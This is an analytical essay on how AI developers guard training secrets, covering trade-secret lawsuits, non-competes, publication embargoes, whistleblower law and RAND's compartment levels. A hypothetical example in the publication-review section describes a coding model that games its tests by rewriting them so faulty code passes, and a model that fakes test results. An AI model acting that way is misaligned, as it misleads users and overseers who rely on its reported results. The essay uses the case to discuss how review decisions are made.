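Trade-secret law still applies after an employee leaves. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects technical information, however it is stored, if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Disclosing a secret from memory can break the law. But under the Act, a court may not stop someone from taking a job. A judge can attach conditions to the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, and what the person knows is not enough evidence on its own.

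The employer can therefore forbid a former researcher from revealing a particular secret, but it cannot stop them from taking the job where they would be most likely to reveal it. It usually has to wait for signs of wrongdoing before it can act, and there are few signs when someone reveals a secret in conversation.

### What courts have restrained in practice

The case against Li shows that a California court can temporarily bar someone from working on competing technology when it has evidence of copying. Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) on September 2, five days after xAI sued. She ordered Li to hand over his personal devices and passwords for up to 14 days so that specialists could find and remove xAI's files. Until xAI confirmed the deletion of all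 its confidential information in his possession, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss generative AI with OpenAI's staff.

The order resembled a non-compete, but its restriction would end once xAI confirmed that the files were gone. Li could then have worked on generative AI for a competitor, with everything he remembered. The order was also due to expire on October 7 unless the court or the parties extended it. Li never joined OpenAI.

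xAI did much worse when it sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It named eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time and accused two of them of copying source code onto personal devices. Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). Two of the employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter at around the time of the alleged copying, but xAI had no facts to suggest that the recruiter encouraged it. Nor had xAI plausibly claimed that anyone used its secrets at OpenAI.

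xAI's lawyers had argued that they could not have such evidence before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Judge Lin was not persuaded. She let xAI rewrite its complaint but refused to pause the case for six months while it investigated, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). In her view, xAI should have looked into the facts before suing.

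In June she dismissed the rewritten complaint and did not allow another attempt. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets. This may be the most important point for AI developers, because interviewers in any technical field ask candidates what they have worked on, and candidates have good reason to give an impressive answer.

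A court will act against a hiring company if there is enough evidence that it obtained confidential information. In April 2026, in a dispute between two companies that supply data services to AI developers, another federal judge in California barred one from using or disclosing confidential information it had allegedly gained by interviewing and then hiring the other's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

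Apple's dispute with OpenAI is about consumer hardware rather than AI research, but it tests the same law on a much larger scale. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to work for it, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI encouraged candidates who still worked at Apple to study confidential materials before their interviews and to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

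In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Those 14 are fewer than 4% of the 400 who moved. Apple had first wanted to inspect every device and storage system that held its secrets, which the judge called a "huge ask". The reported terms leave the former Apple staff free to work at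 OpenAI.

In November, OpenAI accused Apple of stealing its trade secrets and using "expansive employment restraints" to keep engineers from joining OpenAI (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). OpenAI also claims that Apple's practices allow Apple to accuse "virtually any departing employee" of stealing (CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*). Apple denies the counterclaims. Its amended complaint, reported on December 1, says that discovery has uncovered 481 stolen trade secrets (Clough, 2026, *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware*).

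Apple has got further than xAI largely because it came to court with more evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. Its claims involve a laptop, internal messages, physical parts and tens of thousands of downloaded files. A developer that suspects a former researcher of describing a training method to new colleagues would probably have no such evidence. Like xAI, it would need discovery to find the evidence but could not reach discovery without already having some.

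### Substitutes for a non-compete

London-based Google DeepMind is the only leading developer known to rely on non-competes. British courts enforce them if they go no further than an employer reasonably needs to protect its business. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that DeepMind bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while continuing to pay their normal salaries. This resembles garden leave, a paid notice period during which a departing employee does no work and may not join a rival. Some trading firms use similar restrictions.

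Such a delay can be long enough to matter. At the historical pace of algorithmic progress, a secret that halves the computing power needed for training gives an eight-month lead. A 12-month wait would outlast that lead, and a six-month wait would cover most of it. The researcher's knowledge of more recent projects would also become outdated. A wait does less to protect insights that remain useful for years, such as a better basic design for models.

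Under a year-long paid non-compete, a developer pays a year's salary for no work. Nolan reports that some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, and a developer that kept one of them idle would be paying only to delay their move to a competitor. The researcher, meanwhile, would fall behind in a fast-moving field. A long non-compete may also put off good candidates, who can choose an employer in California instead.

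DeepMind's non-competes have not permanently kept its researchers away from competitors. In Zeki's data, three out of five people who recently left had joined one of just three rivals. Non-competes are therefore a poor way to keep staff. They may still have delayed these moves, which is their purpose, but the figures don't show how many people waited before starting their new jobs.

A Californian developer can offer a departing researcher a paid notice period but cannot enforce it as DeepMind can. The researcher can generally turn down the money and start at a rival immediately. The developer can still cut off their access to sensitive systems as soon as they give notice, which protects files and new projects but not what they already know.

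Pay is the more common way to keep people. According to Nolan, Reuters found that OpenAI offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional equity of $20 million or more, to stop researchers from joining a start-up founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. A developer can afford that for a few people who know its most important secrets, but hardly for everyone who knows something useful.

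A payment also stops giving an employee a reason to stay once they have received it. xAI says it helped Li sell about $7 million of shares partly because it wanted to keep him. He received the last payment on July 25 and resigned on July 28. Payments spread over several years give people a reason to stay until the next one, but a rival can offer to replace whatever they would forfeit. A California law, AB 692, also bars most contracts signed since January 2026 from requiring workers to repay their employer if they leave, although some signing bonuses are exempt.

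Exit interviews cost far less. Defense contractors already debrief departing cleared employees to remind them that their duty to protect classified information continues. An AI developer could use the interview to go through a departing researcher's projects and say which findings it considers secret. This would directly help those who don't realize what is proprietary, and make it harder for anyone to claim later that they didn't know.

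If the company uses the interview to tell a departing researcher which five of its findings matter most, it gives them a ranked list to take to their next employer. Honest researchers need the list to know what to keep confidential, but someone dishonest could sell it. The sensible compromise is to discuss only what the person has already worked on, and to do so before they have a start date elsewhere. The company will often be too late, because it may not learn of the new job until the researcher resigns.

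Developers can also make their nondisclosure agreements more specific. The agreement xAI had Li sign defined confidential information to include any non-public information "that a competitor of Company could use to Company's competitive disadvantage". This definition covers nearly everything a researcher learns at work, so it does little to help them decide what they may say.

Broadly worded confidentiality agreements also carry a legal risk. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court held a trading firm's confidentiality agreement with a former employee void. The agreement was so broad that it would have kept him out of his field indefinitely, so the court treated it as a de facto non-compete.

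A compartment-specific agreement avoids both problems. A researcher who joins a compartment signs a short document describing the protected work, and signs again on leaving. This gives the developer a record of who knew what and when, which it would need in court. It also adds administrative work, because someone has to define each compartment, update the descriptions as the research changes, and protect documents that together describe the developer's best ideas. Even a perfect agreement only forbids disclosure, so the developer still has to detect any disclosure that happens.

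New employers can also take precautions. OpenAI says it requires all new employees to agree not to bring or use confidential information from earlier jobs. This protects OpenAI against lawsuits and may discourage people from bringing files. It works less well for remembered techniques, because new hires must judge alone which parts of their experience they may use, and their new colleagues benefit if they interpret the agreement loosely.

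### The case for letting researchers leave

Many economists and legal scholars think California's ban on non-competes, which a security officer would see as a hole in the law, is one reason the state has a technology industry worth protecting. Ronald Gilson made the best-known version of this argument in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which had been its equal in the 1970s and later fell behind. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so Californian engineers could carry know-how from one company to the next, and each company lost some of its own secrets but benefited from those of the others.

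Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of the theory in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006) and found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law played some part. But workers in other Californian industries moved no more often than their counterparts elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

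Changes in the law provide better evidence, because researchers can compare the same place before and after. Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older statute. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), found that inventors in the state changed jobs less often afterward, especially those who specialized in narrow technical fields. Frontier AI researchers fit that description well. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian, Chang, Sakakibara and colleagues, in *Locked In?* (2022), estimated that mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

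Effects on innovation are harder to measure. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) studied changes in state law between 1991 and 2014 and found that a typical move toward stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16–19% over the following ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure for AI, where developers keep many of their best techniques secret. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) found that when states enforced non-competes more strictly, established knowledge-intensive companies invested more, but fewer new companies started up.

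AI developers have benefited from employees' freedom to join or start a competitor. In its answer to xAI's lawsuit, OpenAI noted that several of xAI's founders had come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Strict non-competes might have delayed xAI and Anthropic or prevented them from forming.

These studies measure patents, wages and new companies but not the harm if a dangerous technique reaches a hostile government, so they don't settle the security question. A non-compete would do little to prevent that harm, though, because a spy can steal secrets without changing employers, and a contract won't deter someone willing to commit espionage. It would mainly slow down honest researchers who move to domestic competitors, and Gilson credits that movement for Silicon Valley's success. A non-compete would be more useful against a lawful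 move to a developer abroad, if a court there would enforce it.

Freedom to leave also gives researchers some power over their employers. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and said publicly that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing may have contributed to some departures. Under a 12-month non-compete, a researcher who objected to a developer's conduct could resign, but would have to wait a year before doing the same work at a more careful competitor.

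## The norm of open publication and public speech

Machine-learning researchers usually share their work with outsiders as part of the job. They submit papers to conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and often post them online before they are accepted. A bank or defense contractor would treat most such disclosures as breaches, or at best as exceptions that need permission.

### What publication is worth

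A paper carries its authors' names, so it gives them a reputation they can take to another employer. A hiring manager who has never met a candidate can read their papers and see how many other researchers have built on them. Candidates whose best work is secret can't describe it without breaking their confidentiality agreements.

The right to publish is therefore a kind of pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had several job offers and found that the jobs that let them publish tended to offer lower salaries. Two-decade-old data on biologists can't show how much salary an AI researcher would give up to publish, but an employer that withdraws the right should expect to have to make up for it in some way.

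Employers also use papers to recruit. One person told Sifted that DeepMind at first offered people a job that was purely research, with no need to earn a profit. In 2022 the lab produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, so ambitious graduates knew to apply there.

Prepublication review would hinder a machine-learning researcher's career much more than it hinders a defense engineer's. Defense contractors need the government's approval to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract, but most engineers depend for promotion on people inside the program who have seen their work. The machine-learning profession judges researchers by their published work, which they would need permission to publish under the same rule.

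Government review also has stronger legal backing. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had skipped the review, even though the government's case did not depend on the book containing classified information. But government reviewers work under a limit that companies don't have, because Executive Order 13526 (2009) forbids officials to classify information in order to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Authors still complain of slow and arbitrary reviews. Five former officials sued over them, and a federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021.

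### From routine publication to selective release

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). In February 2019 it released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing fears of misuse, and held back the full version until November, but it still explained how the model worked. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

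OpenAI has since released some open-weight models, called gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run. But the weights don't reveal how the company trained the models.

Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In May 2024 DeepMind published a paper on its protein-structure system AlphaFold 3 without releasing the code. Scientists protested that they couldn't check the results, and DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later.

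Anthropic restricted publication early on for another reason. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up the field. It did publish safety research.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

At the start of April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

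DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. As Nolan reports it, the reply did not dispute the embargo.

A six-month publication delay makes sense if the aim is to keep a commercial lead, because, like a six-month non-compete, it covers most of the time that a typical large improvement stays ahead of competitors. But it can also cause researchers to miss a conference deadline or allow another lab to publish the same result first.

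ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind not only delayed papers but blocked some entirely, including comparisons that put its Gemini models in a bad light. Researchers also said that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Security can't easily justify withholding an unflattering comparison, because a foreign government can't build anything from a poor test result. If these accounts are right, DeepMind's reviewers could block papers to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, two reasons for which Executive Order 13526 forbids government officials to classify information.

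Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold is an awkward example, since the reported embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI rather than all of DeepMind's science. A better example is the transformer paper, which a current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing to everyone today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

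Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call for publication review only at the fourth of their five insight security levels (ISLs), which protect algorithmic insights against increasingly capable attackers. ISL4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, and its review covers papers, blog posts and social media. By that level, the developer should also have isolated networks, travel restrictions and searches at the exits. A company that adopts only publication review may slow its competitors, but a capable spy agency has many other ways to obtain the insights. The researchers take no position on which insights a developer should publish.

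### Whether the embargo drove researchers away

Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind began to lose its hold on talent around the time it tightened its publication rules. Zeki's researchers suggest the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. This is plausible, but several other things changed around the same time.

DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google research group, in April 2023 and turned toward building Gemini. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that leading companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and that the fall was particularly steep at DeepMind. The researchers think competition may explain part of DeepMind's fall, and that its new role in developing a product probably does too. Publication was therefore shrinking before the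 embargo was publicly known.

If the embargo drove people out, DeepMind should have lost the most ground in generative AI, and Zeki's data fit that prediction. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of those who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. But rivals were also bidding hardest for language-model specialists, so higher pay elsewhere would have produced the same pattern.

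The researchers' destinations are evidence against Zeki's explanation. Most of those who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and a researcher who mainly wanted to publish new training methods would be unlikely to choose Anthropic or OpenAI. The explanation better fits those who founded companies, such as David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, because founders can set their own publication rules. But founders can also own much more of the company, so even their departures don't clearly support the explanation.

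The five current and former staff who spoke to Nolan about the departures cited large cash offers from rivals, stock in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. The Financial Times also reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors within a year. A scientist moved from proteins to Gemini has lost their research subject as well as the right to publish quickly.

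Researchers and academics do accept jobs that limit what they can say. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, drawn by higher pay and perhaps even more by the chance to see the newest systems from inside. The same things probably attract machine-learning researchers too.

The embargo was probably one part of a larger change in what DeepMind offered its researchers, and a smaller part than pay or the shift to products. DeepMind could test this by checking whether researchers whose papers it delayed left more often than similar colleagues whose papers it didn't delay, but outsiders don't have the data to do so.

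### How much the developers still publish, and on what

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six American universities. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, which gave DeepMind 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. OpenAI's total is about one paper a month, though its papers were cited 278 times on average.

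Papers on safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. Much of the companies' work concerned alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with areas such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial use. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publicize problems in products they already sell, partly because the evidence could help someone sue them.

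However, companies don't always leave research unpublished to keep it secret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that a company may simply not want to go through the process of writing a paper.

More recent evidence suggests that most staff still do not publish. In July 2026, a team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford reported that only eight people at OpenAI had written five or more papers, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The company employs about 4,500. The study's main finding was that 52.4% of 317 highly valued AI start-ups had never led a paper. This is less informative about frontier developers because many of these start-ups sell software and may do little research. The study has not been peer reviewed and leaves out DeepMind and Meta.

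The share of experimental papers with an industry author at five AI conferences also fell from its peak after 2018–2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), while the remaining industry papers documented their methods better. One suggested reason is that companies publish code and data that no longer give them an edge. The fall may be modest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11%, and has dropped by 14% since 2020.

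Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models were also the least transparent, with little information about how developers train them, according to *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (News, 2026). Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what independent evaluators of their models publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

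### One paper with three kinds of content

A developer that wants to publish safety research but keep its training methods secret has to tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard that is. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on the technique in 2017, partly because they wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later became one of the techniques that made chatbots useful enough to sell. A reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have approved the paper as safety research and thereby disclosed a valuable commercial method.

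Suppose a team studies why its company's coding model cheats, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. The draft paper reports that the model already on sale cheats on 4% of tasks, and that the cheating develops when training rewards only the final answer. It then describes a way to score the intermediate steps, which removes most of the cheating and makes that stage of training 30% cheaper.

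Suppose a paper describes a valuable scoring method and also reports that a model fakes its test results. If the reviewer must approve or embargo the whole paper, the method will probably delay the rest, and customers would go six months without learning about the faked results. It would be better for the reviewer to decide on each part separately.

| Part of the paper | Who needs it | What a rival would gain | Decision |
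|---|---|---|---|
| The model on sale cheats on 4% of tasks | Customers and regulators | A sales argument | Publish now |
| Rewarding only final answers leads to cheating | Other developers, academics | A warning about a common mistake | Repeat the experiment on a small public model, then publish |
| The scoring method | Developers with the same problem | 30% cheaper training | Hold for six months, then publish unless a reviewer renews the hold |

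The reviewer then has to check whether the published parts reveal the secret one. Suppose a chart on cheating shows that the old method needed 10,000 training steps to reach a given score and the new one needed 7,000. Anyone can see from the chart how many fewer steps the new method takes, so the reviewer has to remove it. Even without the chart, a competent rival who learns that rewarding only final answers causes trouble will try rewarding something else, and may find the method within weeks.

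Holding back the scoring method also leaves other companies' customers with models that cheat. The developer could share the method with its rivals in confidence, but that would also give them the 30% saving. No review procedure can remove this conflict, because the same method is both the safety fix and the commercial technique.

AI developers can usefully borrow separation of duties from banks. The manager of the coding product has a reason to hide the 4% figure, just as a loan officer has a reason to hide a bad loan. The developer can let that manager argue for delaying release of the scoring method but give someone else the decision on the safety finding. The reviewer who decides must understand the experiment and not have worked on it, and in a specialized field there may be few such people. The researchers also have to write and defend two or three documents instead of one.

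### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Employees may also want to warn the public that their employer is doing something dangerous. A confidentiality agreement written to protect techniques can stop them, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticizing the company, can stop them even if they reveal no secrets.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the shares in the company's profits they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

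Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. He also said he hadn't known about it, but Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. They still had a duty to keep trade secrets, so OpenAI gave up no protection for its algorithmic insights.

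In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar employees from criticizing them over risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets.

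Their last request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This is the hardest request for a security officer to accept, because the employee would decide whether the channels had failed, and a published secret can't be recalled if the employee was wrong. But without this option, a company could ignore every internal report and still forbid its staff to tell anyone else. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

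### Protected channels in defense, banking and AI

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, adopted some of the letter's ideas. Under the law, developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not punish certain employees for reporting dangers, or use a contract or policy to stop them from doing so. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

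These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on training and happens to find a problem may not be covered. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This part of the law does not protect outside evaluators, because they are not employees.

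Defense contractors' and banks' employees have broader protection in some respects.

| | Defense contractor | Bank | AI developer in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff may report | Lawbreaking or gross mismanagement on a government contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Possible lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Suspected lawbreaking; risk staff may also report specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
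| Who may receive the report | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, company managers | Federal bank regulators, the US attorney general | State and federal authorities, managers able to act |
| Does the protection extend to journalists? | No | No | No |

An engineer at a defense contractor who finds that a missile's safety switch fails can take classified evidence to an inspector general's office with investigators who hold security clearances. A bank employee can go to examiners who already know the bank. California's attorney general has no comparable history of inspecting AI developers, and an official who has never seen a training run may not understand a warning about one.

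Reporting some concerns is also a routine part of a bank clerk's job. Strauss and colleagues explain that a bank must file a Suspicious Activity Report when it detects a transaction that may involve a crime, and that the law shields the bank and its staff from civil liability for reports made in good faith. SB 53 moves a little in this direction by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But if the company decides that an event doesn't count as one, an employee who reports it still takes a personal risk.

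Federal trade-secret law also protects anyone at a developer who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That person is immune from liability under trade-secret law. Again, this is little help if the danger they want to report breaks no law.

Employees still turn to journalists. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most capable models. None of the laws in the table protects such conversations, and a company could treat them as leaks.

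The software that finds leakers can also find whistleblowers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection at ISL2, well before ISL4, where a monitoring program examines the content of messages sent by staff who handle critical insights. A developer that reached ISL4 would have to stop its investigators from reading whistleblowers' reports about the company. It could exempt messages to a short list of regulators' addresses and let staff use an outside hotline for everything else. A thief would gain nothing by emailing secrets to the attorney general, but might try to abuse a broader exemption, for example by sending them to an accomplice posing as a lawyer.

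## Small research teams that need broad access

Banks and defense contractors can usually decide in advance who needs access to what, but AI researchers often need access that nobody anticipated.

### One improvement and the six people who handle it

Suppose a six-person team tests the training trick from the earlier example, where reordering the training data saves a fifth of the computing power. The team has a researcher, a training engineer, a data specialist, an infrastructure engineer, an evaluator and a lead.

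The researcher suspects that a model learns more if it sees the most difficult text last. She searches the company's records of earlier experiments, including other teams' failures, to see whether anyone has already tried this. The training engineer then changes the code that feeds text to the model. Other teams use the same code, so he has to read enough of it to be sure he won't break their work. The data specialist writes a rule that scores each document for difficulty and sorts the documents by score.

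The infrastructure engineer starts a small test run on a few hundred chips. Her settings file lists the model's size, the mix of data and the sorting rule, so anyone who reads it learns most of the method. On the second day the model's error, which should fall steadily, jumps. The cause could be the new code, a bad batch of data, poor settings or a faulty chip. After an afternoon of comparing logs, the team finds that the sorting rule put thousands of nearly identical files next to each other while the model was still changing its weights in large steps. The data specialist and the engineer had each seen nothing wrong in their own part, and they found the fault only by looking at the data and the code together.

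After the team fixes this, the evaluator compares the new model with one whose training data was in the usual order. The new model does suspiciously well on one exam. She searches the training data and finds the exam's questions in the difficult text used last in training. If she'd had access only to the finished model, she might have reported the high score as a breakthrough.

| Stage | Who does most of the work | What they must see |
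|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researcher | Records of earlier experiments, including other teams' failures |
| Code | Training engineer | The idea and the shared training code |
| Data | Data specialist | The training data and the reason for sorting it |
| Test run | Infrastructure engineer | The full settings, the logs and the state of the chips |
| Debugging | Everyone who built or ran the test | One another's code, data and logs |
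| Evaluation | Evaluator | The new model's answers, its training data and the results for the old model |

The team lead has to understand all of this to decide whether the company should use the trick in its next big model, so all six people end up knowing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise say that teams often need broad access to implement and improve real training techniques.

### Separation of duties on a team of six

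Under separation of duties, one person might write a change, a second review it, a third run it and a fourth judge the result. This would make it harder for an employee to plant a flaw or fake a finding, and it would catch some honest mistakes.

People also get sick, take holidays and go to conferences, so each duty needs a deputy. If nobody may hold two duties, even as a deputy, four duties need eight people, but the team has six.

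Suppose each person is away for 15% of working days, or about eight weeks a year, and that absences are independent. Without deputies, all four people are present on about 52% of days (0.85⁴). If the two remaining team members each act as deputy for one duty, all four duties are covered on about 69% of days, so the six-person team could not complete the whole procedure on almost a third of days. With eight people, enough to have a deputy for every duty, coverage would rise to 91%.

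The team could borrow two deputies from another team, but they would have to learn the secret to be useful, so this control against sabotage would make a leak more likely. Under the earlier formula for departures, with 80% of staff staying for two years, the chance that someone who knows the secret leaves within a year rises from 49% with six people to 59% with eight.

The team could instead train everyone to do all four jobs and require only that four different people handle each change. Six people can manage that on most days. But everyone would then need access to everything, which defeats the purpose of need-to-know restrictions.

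A less ambitious but more practical rule is to have one person write each change to the shared training code and another review it. A team of six can nearly always find a reviewer, but the same two people may also run the experiment and interpret the results, which a bank would not accept.

### Access lists that go out of date

A defense contractor can keep a fairly stable list of who needs access to what, because a contract may involve the same tasks for years, but a research team's needs can change in weeks. At the start of the example, a security officer could reasonably have given the evaluator access to only the test model's answers. Two weeks later, the evaluator needed the training data. If approval took three days, the team would wait or, more likely, ask the data specialist to run the search for her, which would bypass the access list.

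Researchers can also accumulate permissions they no longer need. Suppose a researcher begins a new experiment every three weeks and needs access to two new collections of code or data each time. If nobody removes the old permissions, after a year she has 34 but uses only two. Even with quarterly reviews, she would go through about four experiments between checks.

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warns that AI models make forgotten permissions easier to find and exploit. OpenAI also uses AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The models could do this tedious part of a security officer's job every night instead of every quarter, although someone still has to decide which permissions are excessive.

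Permissions that expire automatically would also help. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that administrators' special privileges expire after a set time, and that systems grant access based on facts such as a person's role and current project. A similar rule for researchers would remove most of the 34 permissions.

Neither measure helps a researcher who doesn't know which earlier experiments to ask for. The company could let everyone search a list of titles while restricting the contents, but a title such as "Sorting by difficulty fails in very large models" gives away the finding.

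### How RAND's compartments become stricter

RAND's framework introduces compartments in four steps, from ISL2 to ISL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data. Another team has invented a cheaper way to train models, and she needs to know how the savings depend on the data mix.

Without compartments or basic security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company has secured its accounts and computers, but any employee who logs in can still open the recipe. At higher levels, Dr. Chen receives only a summary.

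| Level | How the company separates knowledge | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her account gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments have codewords, access lists and their own nondisclosure agreements, and software enforces the boundaries | A member of the other compartment writes a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a logged channel | The same, but a series of requests to other compartments would set off an alert |
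| ISL4 | Each compartment has separate encryption keys | Two authorized people approve the summary, which carries a marker unique to her copy | The same, even if the intruder controls all her compartment's servers, and investigators can trace a leaked copy |
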